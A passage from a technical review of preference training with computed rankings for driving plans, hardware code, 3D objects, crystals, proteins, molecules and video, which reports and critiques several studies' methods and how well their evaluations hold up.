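The method first prompts a language model, Llama-2-7B, for the steps of a driving task such as turning right at a traffic light. It then prompts the model to rewrite those steps in a fixed vocabulary of ten observations, such as "car from left" and "pedestrian at right", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight. A parser turns the rewritten steps into a *finite-state controller*, which has one state per step and rules that set the action and the next state based on what the car observes.

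To test a controller, the checker also needs a description of the road. People supply this as a second machine, the world model, whose states are combinations of observations and whose arrows show which combination can follow which. Ten observations allow 1,024 combinations, and the method drops those that can't occur. The model checker, a program called NuSMV, joins the two machines and searches every sequence of events they can produce together. It compares these sequences with 15 traffic rules written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". One of the rules is

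$$\Phi_5 = \Box\big(\text{car from left} \lor \text{pedestrian at right} \;\rightarrow\; \neg\,\text{turn right}\big)$$

The box means "always", ∨ means "or", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The formula means that whenever a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right, the vehicle must not be turning right. If the vehicle breaks this rule at any point in any possible sequence, NuSMV returns that sequence as a *counterexample*.

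Yang and colleagues show the plans that the model wrote for a right turn before and after training, slightly shortened here:

| Before training | After training |
|---|---|
| 1. Watch the traffic light. | 1. Observe the traffic light. |
| 2. If it turns green, move forward. | 2. Check for a car from the left and a pedestrian on the right. |
| 3. Look left for oncoming traffic. | 3. If there is neither, turn right. |
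| 4. If there is none, check for pedestrians on the right. | |
| 5. If it is safe, turn right. | |

The first plan's controller checks for cars in one state and turns in a later one. NuSMV found a sequence in which the light goes back to red and a car arrives from the left while the controller is dealing with pedestrians. The controller doesn't check the left again, so it turns in front of the car and breaks Φ₅. Yang and colleagues argue that a person inspecting the plan would hardly notice this. The second plan checks for cars and pedestrians in the same step as the turn, and it meets all 15 rules. It observes the traffic light but doesn't base any decision on it, which is acceptable because the rules permit a right turn on red when no car is coming from the left.

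### How much did the driving plans improve?

In each pair of plans for the same task, the chosen output was the one that met more rules, following the count rule from the previous section. This gave about 3,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues trained a small set of weights added to Llama-2-7B for up to 200 epochs, with five random seeds, and tested the model every 20 epochs. The number of rules met rose on both training tasks and held-out validation tasks. Overall, the share of rules met rose from 60% to above 90%, or from 9 of the 15 to about 14.

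Yang and colleagues also ran controllers in Carla, a driving simulator, and recorded what each car observed and did. After training, a larger share of runs obeyed each of the five rules they report. This is a useful second test because the simulator can produce situations that the hand-built world model lacks. They prove that a controller that passes the model checker will also obey the rules in the real system, but only if the world model includes every transition the real system allows. The checker also assumes that every action succeeds.

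The gain on validation tasks shows that the model generalised beyond the training plans. However, the same rules that ranked the training pairs also scored the results, in both the model checker and Carla. No constraint was held out, and nobody judged whether the plans described good driving.

The rules leave a lot of room for bad driving. A car that never moves would meet at least 12 of the 15, or 80%, which is well above the 60% that the original model's plans achieved. It would break only the three rules that require the car to move off eventually, such as

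$$\Phi_{10} = \Box\big(\text{green traffic light} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\neg\,\text{stop}\big)$$

where the diamond means "eventually". None of the 15 rules requires the car to complete the turn it was asked to make. The trained plans that Yang and colleagues print do move and turn, so training doesn't seem to have found this shortcut, but the score alone couldn't rule it out.

The left-turn example shows a milder version of the problem. The original plan waited for a green left-turn light, then waited for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turned. It broke a rule against turning left near other cars without a green left-turn light. The trained plan stops if the left-turn light isn't green and turns if it is. It meets every rule, but it no longer mentions oncoming traffic. That is legal, because oncoming drivers should have a red light. A careful driver would still check for someone running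 the red light, but including that check doesn't improve the plan's score under the rules.

Some of the improvement may also be in wording. The language model translates its own steps into the fixed vocabulary, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this can introduce mistakes. They want training to reduce these mistakes too, so they count plans that are easier to translate as part of the improvement. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the rise from 60% to above 90% comes from better plans and how much comes from phrasing closer to the checker's vocabulary.

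Yang and colleagues accept some overfitting to driving rules and vocabulary because they wanted a specialised model. They don't report how much performance the model lost on other tasks, and 200 epochs is a lot of training on 3,000 pairs.

Their argument that the controllers would work on real roads is weaker. They found that an object detector was similarly accurate on simulator images and real driving photographs, and concluded that the formal guarantee also holds on real roads. But a detector that missed one pedestrian in ten in both settings would pass that comparison, and the controller would act as if those pedestrians weren't there.

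### Removing the constraints to make the rejected output

In the driving study, both outputs in a pair came from the same prompt. *CARL* (constraint-aware reinforcement learning; Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two prompts. In its DPO version, the chosen output is a correct answer to the full prompt x, and the rejected output is an answer to x_{∖C}, the same prompt with the constraints deleted. The ordinary DPO loss then scores both answers against the full prompt, so the policy learns not to answer a constrained prompt as it would if the constraints were missing.

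For the newspaper editor's request, the shortened prompt would ask only for a summary of the hospital article. The model might write 80 clear words that mention neither Okafor nor Reyes, and this summary would be the rejected answer, paired with one that meets the editor's limits. This provides a pair even when every normal sample passes and ordinary DPO has nothing to reject. But the model might also happen to write a 45-word summary that includes both names. CARL checks that the chosen answer is correct but not that the rejected one is wrong, so some pairs will train the policy to avoid a valid answer. Qi and colleagues note that prompts without constraints can still produce valid plans.

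For reinforcement learning, they add a second term to the checker's reward:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{task}}(x,y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\setminus C})\big)$$

R_task is 1 for a correct plan and 0 otherwise. The KL term increases with how much deleting the constraints changes the policy's output distribution. It measures whether the constraints influence the output, not whether the output obeys them, so a policy that reliably violated them would also get a high value. Qi and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this term, and they keep its weight α at 0.001. When they raised α to 0.01, accuracy fell far below the level reached without the term.

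They used three benchmarks. BlocksWorld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks, under rules such as holding only one block at a time. TravelPlanner asks for an itinerary within a budget and with the right food and rooms, and T-Eval asks for a plan that uses software tools. The DPO version was tested only on BlocksWorld, with 100 training problems and 500 test problems. Qwen3-8B solved 31.2% of the test problems before training and the following shares afterwards:

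| Training method | Ordinary version | CARL version |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.4% | 53.8% |
| GRPO | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| PPO | 78.4% | 81.6% |

CARL's advantage with DPO is 12 problems out of 500, a difference that could arise by chance between two runs. But Qi and colleagues report that CARL stayed ahead across the dataset sizes they tried, which makes chance less likely. Accuracy began to decline at 3,200 pairs, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the base model's answers. This is plausible, since 3,200 pairs from 100 problems would be 32 per problem.

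The training algorithm mattered much more than the method for choosing rejected outputs. Ordinary GRPO beat CARL's DPO version by 20 percentage points. But the comparison didn't control for computation. GRPO ran for 150 steps with 64 prompts per step and 8 plans per prompt, so it learned from 76,800 new plans, while DPO used a few thousand pairs generated by the untrained model.

On TravelPlanner, 56.1% of itineraries met every constraint after training with CARL, compared with 45.0% after ordinary GRPO and 2.2% before training. On T-Eval, the F1 score rose only slightly, from 87.3 to 88.1. A control experiment on BlocksWorld supports the idea behind the method, because the benefit depended on which part of the prompt was removed for the comparison. Accuracy was 77.2% when the researchers removed the constraints, but 70.4% when they removed the goal and 71.2% when they removed both, both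 worse than not using the extra term at all.

The skill didn't transfer well to other environments. After GRPO training on BlocksWorld, the CARL model completed 21.1% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, slightly less than the untrained model's 21.9%, though ordinary GRPO did worse at 18.8%. On TripCraft, a harder travel benchmark, a CARL model trained on TravelPlanner produced a fully valid plan 1.1% of the time.

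### Hardware code ranked by tests

*Insights from Verification* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) has a stronger test than the driving study because it measures results on benchmarks that other researchers wrote. The task is to write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, from a written specification. A *testbench* is a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and compares its outputs with the expected ones.

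Few public datasets contain testbenches, so the researchers had GPT-4o write them. GPT-4o chose up to five important test cases for each design, drafted a testbench and added cases until the tests ran at least 90% of the lines in a reference design. If the expected outputs differed from the reference design's outputs, GPT-4o changed the expected outputs. This process gave 6,704 usable testbenches.

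Each model, already fine-tuned on Verilog, then wrote two designs per specification, and the one that passed more test cases became the chosen output. Wang and colleagues discarded a pair if either design failed to compile. This left 1,782 to 2,267 pairs for each of six models, so roughly seven in ten specifications produced no usable pair.

DPO with β = 0.1 raised the share of designs that were correct on the first attempt by 0.2 to 4.0 percentage points for all six models on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, whose tasks have machine-written descriptions, the largest model lost 0.2 points. The gains are small, but the tests were not used to build the preference pairs.

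To find out where the gain came from, Wang and colleagues trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in several other ways. The table shows how often its first attempt was correct on two of the benchmarks:

| Further training | Examples or pairs | RTLLM v2 | VerilogEval v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Supervised training on code that passed | 1,796 | 49.7% | 48.0% |
| PPO, rewarded for the share of tests passed | 1,796 | 49.3% | 45.4% |
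| DPO, ranked by testbench | 1,796 | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| DPO, ranked by testbench, plus compile failures as rejected outputs | 3,560 | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| DPO, ranked by similarity to the reference text | 4,706 | 52.6% | 48.2% |

Training only on the passing code did almost nothing, so the rejected designs matter. Adding pairs in which the rejected design didn't compile removed the gain, although a compiler error is the clearest failure a checker can report. The most awkward result for the method is in the last row, where designs were ranked by how many short word sequences they share with the reference code, without running them. On first attempts, this did about as well as ranking by testbench. The testbench ranking has a clearer lead when the model gets five attempts and needs only one to be correct, with 66.4% against 62.0% on RTLLM v2 and 64.7% against 61.2% on VerilogEval v2.

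Wang and colleagues suggest that PPO did badly because the model learned to pass more test cases without writing better circuits, and that DPO avoids this by comparing pairs. This explanation requires the PPO model's test scores to have risen during training, which they don't show. DPO's pairs also come from the same testbenches, so comparing outputs in pairs doesn't correct for errors the testbenches miss. Poorly chosen PPO settings could explain the result equally well, especially since PPO beat DPO by 27 points in the BlocksWorld experiments.

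### What a passing test leaves unchecked

Suppose a specification asks for a circuit that adds two numbers, and the model writes one that combines them bit by bit with "or". The circuit returns 3 for 1 and 2, and 12 for 4 and 8, both correct. A testbench with only those two cases would pass it and report full line coverage, meaning that the tests ran every line. The error appears only when both numbers have a 1 in the same binary position, as in 1 + 1, where the circuit returns 1. Two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations, so no testbench can try them all, and line coverage doesn't show whether the tests included the inputs that would expose an error.

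In Wang and colleagues' data, the reference design can be wrong as well. Commercial language models wrote the code in the dataset, and the researchers had the specifications written from it. When GPT-4o changes an expected output to match a buggy reference, the testbench then requires the bug. A design that followed normal engineering practice could then rank below one that reproduced the bug.

*AutoVeriFix* (2025) defines a testbench's false-pass rate as the share of passing designs that are functionally incorrect. If 100 designs pass and 10 are incorrect, the rate is 10%. Measuring it requires a more reliable check, such as *formal equivalence checking*, which tries to prove that two circuits always give the same outputs. In *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for hardware code, this check covers all valid inputs and sequences of states up to a limited depth. It would catch the faulty adder.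 However, as *VeriInteresting* (2026) points out, it needs a trusted reference design and more computation. A reference written by a language model would need a separate check before it could be trusted.

Ordinary software has the same gap. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested each program as a whole and each of its functions separately. Each of their three training sets contained between 1,194 and 1,428 programs that passed the full test suite even though at least one function failed its own tests. These programs remained even though the selection favoured passing programs whose functions all passed too. Users would not encounter all of these failures, because a function can fail on an input that the rest of the program never sends it.

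A failing test also doesn't show where the fault is. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) criticises pairs ranked by pass rate for this reason. Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs that contained both good and bad functions and replaced only the bad ones with reference code, after which 74.9% of the programs passed. DPO would have lowered the log-probability of each whole program, including the functions that worked.

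In their experiments, DPO on whole programs gave small gains at best. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it raised the success rate of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder from 10.1% to 11.5% and left the 1.5-billion-parameter version at 5.4%. Their own method extends KTO, a loss that needs only good or bad labels, by labelling each function as well as the whole program. It raised the larger model to 12.8%. When they ignored the function labels that contradicted the overall result, the score fell to 11.5%, the same as KTO without function labels. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from programs for which a single overall label was too coarse, though the difference is only about two problems out of 148.

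## Does it work for 3D objects, molecules, crystals and video?

Preference training on computed rankings has made generated 3D objects less likely to topple and has tripled the share of generated crystals that a separate model classifies as stable. It has also raised predicted scores for molecules and proteins. The crystal study offers the strongest evidence because it tested its results with methods that were not used to rank the pairs. Most of the other studies used the same measures for ranking and testing, and in some of them the outputs became less varied or matched the prompt less closely.

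### DPO for diffusion models

Plans and programs are text, so a language model gives each one a log-probability that the DPO loss can use. Generators of images and 3D objects are usually *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Many paths lead from noise to the same object, so computing the object's exact probability is impractical. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, uses the model's denoising error as a stand-in. Training adds random noise ε to an output y and asks the network to predict that noise. The squared error is

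$$e_\theta(y) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, t)\|^2$$

where t is the noise level, y_t is the noisy version of the output and ε_θ is the network's prediction. A lower error roughly corresponds to a higher log-probability. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, give the resulting loss, which in the notation used so far is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T w(t)\big[(e_\theta(y_c) - e_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)) - (e_\theta(y_r) - e_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r))\big]\Big)\Big]$$

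Here T is the number of denoising steps and w(t) weights the noise levels. The loss falls when the policy gets better than the reference model at denoising the chosen output, or worse at denoising the rejected one.

Suppose the reference model's error is 0.300 on both outputs, and the policy's errors are 0.299 on the chosen output and 0.301 on the rejected one. With β = 500, the value used in DSO, and T·w(t) set to 1 for simplicity, the margin is 500 × 0.002 = 1 and the loss is 0.31. This β is much larger than the 0.1 common for language models, but it multiplies very small differences. The margin would be the same if the policy's errors were 0.310 and 0.312, even though the policy would then be worse than the reference model at denoising both outputs. This is the diffusion counterpart of likelihood displacement.

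### Objects that stand up

TRELLIS generates a 3D object from a single picture. Even with pictures of stable objects from its own training data, about 30% of its outputs fell over in simulation. Earlier methods optimised each object separately. One built the object from scratch in about two hours, and another repaired a generated object in about 15 minutes. Li and colleagues instead ran the simulations in advance and used the results to train the generator, a method they call direct simulation optimisation (DSO).

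The researchers took 13,000 objects from a public collection, rendered six pictures of each and had TRELLIS generate four 3D objects per picture, for a total of 312,000. They then used the physics simulator MuJoCo to place each generated object upright on flat ground and let it settle. An object counted as stable if it ended up tilted by less than 20°, and 72,000 did. Finally, they trained a small set of added weights in the part of TRELLIS that sets the coarse shape.

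They compared DPO with a loss of their own, *direct reward optimisation* (DRO), which needs no pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = T\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(t)\,(2o(y) - 1)\,e_\theta(y)\big]$$

The label o(y) is 1 for a stable object and 0 for an unstable one, so the factor in brackets is +1 or −1. Training lowers the denoising error on stable objects and raises it on unstable ones. As with KTO, a picture still contributes to training if all four of its objects fell over.

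DRO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as DPO. At the optimum, an object's label equals β times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the picture. Fitting that equation would require computing the picture's term. Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the two label values are far enough apart for the fitted quantity to stay between them throughout training. Every update then raises the probability of stable objects and lowers that of unstable ones, and the picture's term and the reference model both drop out of the loss.

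However, nothing in the DRO loss limits how far the model can drift. Training can raise the error on an unstable object without limit, and the push to raise it doesn't weaken as the error grows. Rafailov and colleagues saw a language model degenerate under a similar unweighted loss. DRO worked here with a small learning rate and 4,000 steps, half as many as DPO used.

For the evaluation, the researchers used 65 objects that they had kept out of training, with 12 pictures of each:

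| Training | Stable | Average tilt | Chamfer distance | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 14.14° | 0.0485 | 73.12 |
| Supervised, on stable objects only | 89.5% | 10.22° | 0.0440 | 76.17 |
| DPO | 95.1% | 5.42° | 0.0480 | 73.62 |
| DRO | 99.0% | 1.88° | 0.0440 | 76.17 |

The last two columns measure how closely each object matches the true shape. Chamfer distance is based on how far points on one surface lie from the other surface, so lower is better. The F-score reflects how much of the two surfaces lies within 0.05 of each other, after scaling the objects to fit a cube with sides of length 1.

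The stability figures would mean little without these columns because, as Li and colleagues point out, a generator could make every object stable by making cubes. A cube would pass MuJoCo's test whatever the picture showed, and only a comparison with the true shape would reveal the mismatch. Fidelity did not fall in this experiment, and it may have improved. The supervised and DRO rows have identical fidelity figures, which looks like a copying error. The DRO figures are plausible, though, because a second DRO run, trained on synthetic pictures, scored 0.0455 and 76.05.

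DSO also preserves fidelity better than repair after generation. On the 11 objects that TRELLIS found hardest, the repair method PhysComp produced an output in only 46.2% of runs. Of those outputs, 80.3% were stable, but the F-score fell from 72.48 to 53.73. DPO reached 82.6% stability on the same objects, with an F-score of 73.07.

Longer training did damage the shapes. Stability kept rising, but the model eventually began to put a flat base under its objects that isn't in the picture. Objects with a base still pass the MuJoCo check. This happened even though the DPO loss includes the reference model, which is consistent with the earlier result that β slows the drift under always-win labels but doesn't stop it.

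Li and colleagues used the same MuJoCo test, with the same 20° limit, to label the training objects and to score new ones. The simulation treats every object as rigid and uniformly dense, so a printed object with a hollow interior may balance differently. Their photographs of 3D prints standing up show that some outputs work outside the simulator, but they don't report how many they printed or how many fell.

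Training also raised the model's stability rate on photographs of two difficult kinds of object, from 67.5% to 85.0% for alarm clocks and from 44.4% to 58.1% for motorcycles, again in MuJoCo. Li and colleagues did not measure diversity. A single photograph does not determine what the back of an object looks like, so a good generator could produce several versions, and one cannot tell from the reported scores whether training reduced them to one.

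### Crystals ranked by energy, novelty and symmetry

In *PLaID++*, Xu, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen-2.5 7B, to write text descriptions of crystals, so the ordinary DPO loss applies. A useful new crystal has to be stable, unique (different from the model's other suggestions) and novel (different from known materials). The paper's main measure, the S.U.N. rate, is the share of outputs that meet all three criteria.

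Stability depends on the *energy above the hull*, which compares a crystal's energy per atom with that of competing materials of the same composition. A crystal is stable if this value is zero or below. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation, can compute it, but takes about 12 hours for 1,000 crystals. Xu and colleagues therefore ranked their training crystals with eqV2, a neural network that approximates DFT and is about 25 times faster.

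They sorted crystals into stable (0 electronvolts per atom or below), metastable (up to 0.08) and unstable, and in each pair preferred the crystal from the more stable category. In other pairs, they preferred a stable novel crystal to a stable known one, or a crystal with the requested symmetry to one without it. Each round used 10,000 to 20,000 pairs, with the previous round's model as the reference.

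Such pairs can't capture uniqueness, because whether a crystal is a duplicate depends on everything else the model has generated, not just on the crystal it is compared with. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by raising the *sampling temperature* in later rounds. A higher temperature flattens the distribution from which the model draws each token. For example, raising it from 1 to 1.5 changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.81 and 0.19. The model then proposes more varied crystals for the next set of pairs, though more of them are unstable.

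Without the higher temperature, the S.U.N. rate started to fall after three or four rounds, while stability kept rising. The model was producing more stable crystals, but from a shrinking range of compounds. Raising the temperature by 0.2 every two rounds worked better than raising it by 0.1 or 0.2 every round.

The way a crystal is written mattered as well. One version of the model listed the coordinates of every atom. The other used *Wyckoff positions*, which give one atom from each symmetric set and leave the symmetry to determine the rest. The last column below divides the S.U.N. rate by the stability rate:

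| Version | Stable | Stable, unique and novel | Share of stable crystals that are unique and novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, before DPO | 7.20% | 2.81% | 39% |
| Coordinates, after DPO | 13.94% | 1.69% | 12% |
| Wyckoff, before DPO | 7.17% | 3.58% | 50% |
| Repeated supervised training | 9.85% | 4.13% | 42% |
| Full PLaID++ | 22.27% | 7.74% | 35% |

With coordinates, DPO nearly doubled stability but left fewer useful crystals than before, so the stability rate alone would have made that run look like a success. The full method more than doubled the yield of useful crystals, but diversity still fell. The share of stable crystals that were unique and novel dropped from half before DPO to about a third afterwards.

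These scores come from eSEN, while a different neural network, eqV2, ranked the pairs. Xu and colleagues chose a second network to avoid rewarding a model that had merely learned eqV2's mistakes. The two networks may still share errors, because several of the same researchers developed both. DFT itself is a better check, and it classed 19.1% of a random sample of 1,000 crystals as stable, close to eSEN's 22.27%. The S.U.N. rate in this sample was 13%, higher than in the full set of 10,000, because a smaller sample contains fewer duplicates. S.U.N. rates from samples of different sizes therefore can't be compared directly.

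The LeMat-GenBench benchmark compares crystals with about 5 million known structures and uses a group of networks to estimate energy. PLaID++ had the highest stability rate (12.4%) and the highest S.U.N. rate (1.0%, against 0.4% for the next best) of the models that Xu and colleagues list. They describe the benchmark as independently designed, but it lists an Andy Xu as an author, which is also the name of PLaID++'s first author. The low S.U.N. rate suggests that many crystals that looked new compared with the 45,231 in the training set were already known or repeated.

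The training pairs for symmetry covered seven space groups (the standard classes of crystal symmetry). The yield of suitable crystals rose by an average of 20% on eight other groups, so some of the gain extended beyond the groups used in training.

The approach worked less well when training targeted a single mechanical property. Xu and colleagues added training pairs that favoured crystals with a high bulk modulus (strong resistance to compression). Training for this property alone reduced the number of high-modulus crystals from 38 to 32 in 1,000, while training on all the objectives together raised it to 54. The researchers ignored the network's predictions above 725 gigapascals because they were probably wrong.

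### How many crystal labels are wrong?

When a neural network estimates energy, its errors carry over into the labels. Xu and colleagues compared eqV2 with DFT on generated crystals whose DFT energies lay within 0.2 electronvolts per atom of the hull. Of the crystals that eqV2 classified as stable, only 59.1% were stable according to DFT. For the looser limit of 0.08 electronvolts per atom, which includes metastable crystals, the figure was 91.5%.

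A wrong category doesn't necessarily reverse a pair. For a reversal, the chosen crystal has to be worse than its category says and the rejected one better. The paper's figures for precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 4% of the crystals that eqV2 placed above the hull were in fact stable, and that about 1.4% of those it called unstable were in fact below the 0.08 limit. If the errors on the two crystals in a pair are independent, the labels divide roughly as follows:

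| Pair | Correct | Both crystals in the same category | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preferred to not stable | 57% | 42% | under 2% |
| Stable or metastable preferred to unstable | 90% | 10% | about 0.1% |

These estimates are for crystals near the hull, and the sample came from the trained model, so earlier rounds may have had different error rates. Pairs of stable and metastable crystals probably have a higher error rate than the first row suggests, because their rejected crystals lie close to the boundary. Still, eqV2's main fault seems to be that it ranks one crystal above another when DFT would place both in the same category. Using several categories helps because most pairs then include an unstable crystal, which eqV2 identifies more reliably.

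### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, but a generated chain may not fold into a stable one. In *Physio-DPO*, Meng (2026) trained ProGen2-XL, a 6.4-billion-parameter language model for protein sequences, on ranked pairs of sequences. The ranking used pLDDT, which is a structure predictor's confidence in the shape it predicts, and an energy computed with the Rosetta modelling software. The rejected sequences included "hard negatives", which have high pLDDT but poor energy.

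Ordinary DPO treats a small difference in energy like a large one. Meng multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that grows with the energy gap δ:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(\delta)\,\log\sigma(\beta h)\big], \qquad \Psi(\delta) = \lambda\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\delta - 50}{10}\right)$$

Here h is the log-ratio gap from the earlier comparison of losses and λ is the maximum weight. Pairs with energy gaps of 30, 50 and 70 receive 12%, 50% and 88% of that maximum. The weights change how quickly the policy learns each pair, but even a pair with a small weight still has its lowest loss at an infinite margin. Regression on the energy gap would instead give each pair a finite target.

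Meng generated 30,000 sequences with each model and counted a sequence as foldable if its pLDDT was above 70:

| Training | Foldable | Energy per residue | Self-consistency error | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | −1.65 | 3.25 Å | 6.1 |
| PPO | 79.2% | −2.48 | 2.15 Å | 12.5 |
| DPO | 83.6% | −2.65 | 1.82 Å | 8.6 |
| Physio-DPO | 92.8% | −3.05 | 1.28 Å | 8.2 |

The measures in the first two columns were also used to rank the training pairs, so gains on them were expected. Self-consistency error is a somewhat different test of structure, but it also relies on computed structures. The choice of rejected sequences mattered more than the new weights. Replacing the hard negatives with random sequences lowered foldability to 76.5%, below the result for ordinary DPO.

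Meng says diversity is preserved, based on perplexity and similarity to the training set. Neither measures how much the generated proteins differ from one another. A model could generate the same new sequence 30,000 times and still have low similarity to its training set.

Laboratory data provide a limited outside check. Across five sets of experiments on existing protein variants, the correlation between the model's log-probability and measured fitness rose from 0.62 before training to 0.67 with DPO and 0.72 with Physio-DPO. This suggests that the model learned something about real proteins, but it doesn't show that the proteins the model generates would fold in a test tube.

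Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *FestDPO*, work with generators that produce a protein backbone, the chain's shape without its side groups, in one or a few steps. Such generators often provide neither a log-probability nor a usable series of denoising steps. FestDPO therefore estimates probability from samples:

$$\hat{\pi}_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[k(\phi(y), \phi(y'))\big]$$

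The function φ turns a structure into a list of features, and k is large when two lists are similar. If many of the policy's samples resemble y, the estimate for y is high. The method makes the same estimate for the reference model and puts both estimates into the DPO loss. This loss provably approaches the true DPO loss as the number of samples grows. The image experiments used 12 samples per estimate by default, which is practical only because the generators are so fast.

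The protein experiments used two datasets of 8,000 pairs. In the first, the preferred backbone in each pair was the one with more β-sheet, a common folded structure, and training raised the average β-sheet share from 15.3% to 29.5%. In the second, it was the one with the lower self-consistency error. One program designs a sequence for the backbone, another predicts how that sequence would fold, and the error is the distance between the predicted shape and the original backbone. Training reduced this error from 9.3 to 7.4 Å, which is still a poor match because it is almost twice the spacing between neighbouring amino acids in a chain.

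In both cases the same measure ranked the pairs and scored the results. Diversity fell slightly, with the average similarity between generated backbones rising from 0.281 to 0.292 when training for β-sheets and to 0.294 when training for self-consistency. A competing method, DrPO, lost a little more diversity and gained less on both targets.

### Molecules that drift from their starting point

Drug chemists often try to improve a promising molecule without changing its *scaffold*, the core framework of rings and links. In *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models*, Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built training data based on this practice. Each example consists of a scaffold and two molecules that contain it, one better than the other. The dataset includes a pair only if the two molecules differ by a single fragment, share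 about 90% of their structure and show a large enough improvement in predicted properties from one to the other.

The researchers measured similarity with the Tanimoto coefficient, which divides the number of structural features that two molecules share by the number that appear in either. If one molecule has 40 features, the other has 45 and they share 35, the coefficient is 35/50, or 0.7.

They first fine-tuned language models on improved molecules and then applied DPO with different learning rates and values of β. The hardest task asked for improvements in four predicted properties at once, including entry into the brain and activity at a dopamine receptor. An attempt succeeded if at least one generated candidate met every target:

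| Training | Success | Relative improvement | Similarity to starting molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 51.8% | 3.27 | 0.52 |
| DPO, learning rate 0.000001, β = 0.1 | 55.2% | 3.89 | 0.47 |
| DPO, learning rate 0.000005, β = 0.1 | 74.4% | 6.42 | 0.35 |
| DPO, learning rate 0.00001, β = 0.5 | 72.2% | 6.63 | 0.34 |
| DPO, learning rate 0.00001, β = 0.1 | 82.0% | 8.32 | 0.27 |

Stronger updates gave larger gains but less similar molecules. Xiong and colleagues consider this useful because a chemist can choose the update strength to suit the project. But the scaffold filters, which limited the training data to closely related molecules, did not keep the policy near its starting point. At a similarity of 0.27, many outputs would no longer count as small edits.

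The learning rate had more effect than β. Cutting it to a tenth raised similarity from 0.27 to 0.47, while a fivefold increase in β raised it only to 0.34. At the lowest learning rate tested, β made no consistent difference. This pattern is expected if the amount of training, rather than the KL penalty, determines how far the policy moves. The loss printed in the paper also leaves out the reference model. That may be shorthand, but if the code matches the formula, β does not penalise drift from that model.

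The improvement figures can be large even when the final value is low, because relative improvement divides the gain by the starting value. A predicted activity that rises from 0.01 to 0.10, for example, counts as an improvement of 9. All the property values come from predictors, so none of these gains is a measured effect of a drug.

Similarity to the starting molecule serves the same purpose here as shape fidelity does for 3D objects. LLaMA, a general language model, met the target for dopamine-receptor activity in 71.4% of cases when prompted with five examples, up from 12.8% without examples. But the similarity of its outputs to the starting molecules dropped from 0.70 to 0.15, so it had mostly replaced the molecules instead of improving them.

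### Video and learned detectors

A 3D object can go straight into a physics simulator, but a video file contains only pixels, with no record of the mass of a cup or the volume of water in it. A checker for physical plausibility therefore has to interpret the picture, and general vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, do this badly. *PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which water pours into a container but the water level never rises, and two leading models classify the clip as realistic.

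PhyDetEx is a vision-language model trained to detect and explain violations of physics in video. Its training data consist of 2,588 pairs of clips. Each pair starts with a real video and its caption. A language model rewrites the caption to describe something physically impossible, and a video generator produces a clip from the new text. Another model then discards pairs in which the impossible event isn't visible. The real clip is always labelled "plausible" and the generated clip "implausible".

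Wang and colleagues wanted to stop detectors from equating "generated" with "implausible". They had found that vision-language models catch more violations when told that a clip is generated, but also reject more plausible clips. Matching the two clips' backgrounds and objects removes some misleading clues. However, every plausible training clip is real and every implausible one is generated, so a detector could label the whole training set correctly just by spotting signs of a video generator.

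The test set is better designed. Its 250 implausible clips came from video generators given ordinary prompts, and people marked the violations. Its 250 plausible clips include both real and generated video, so a detector that rejected everything generated would get the real clips right but the plausible generated ones wrong.

This matters for DPO because both clips in a preference pair would normally come from the generator. If the detector partly measures how real a clip looks, it may score sharp footage of water passing through a cup above blurry footage of water filling it. Training on such pairs could improve image quality more than physical accuracy. A test on clips from another source, judged by people or by a separately trained detector, would help to distinguish these two effects.

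### Ranking signals and evaluation measures

The next table shows what ranked each study's preference pairs and what scored its results. DRO uses labels on single objects instead of pairs, so the first column for DSO also covers those labels. The PhyDetEx row describes the detector, not a video generator.

| Study | What ranked the pairs | What scored the result | Independent? | Diversity | Fidelity |
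|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 3D objects | MuJoCo, 20° tilt limit | The same test; true shapes for fidelity | No for stability, yes for fidelity | Not measured | Held steady or improved; fell with excessive training |
| Xu and colleagues, crystals | eqV2 energy, novelty and symmetry | eSEN; DFT on 1,000 crystals; outside benchmark | Largely for stability; no for novelty or symmetry | Smaller share of stable crystals unique and novel; total yield doubled | More crystals with the requested symmetry |
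| Meng, protein sequences | pLDDT and Rosetta energy | The same measures; self-consistency; laboratory data on existing variants | Mostly no | Variety among outputs not measured | No target structure to match |
| Lee and colleagues, protein backbones | β-sheet share or self-consistency | The same measures | No | Fell slightly | No target structure to match |
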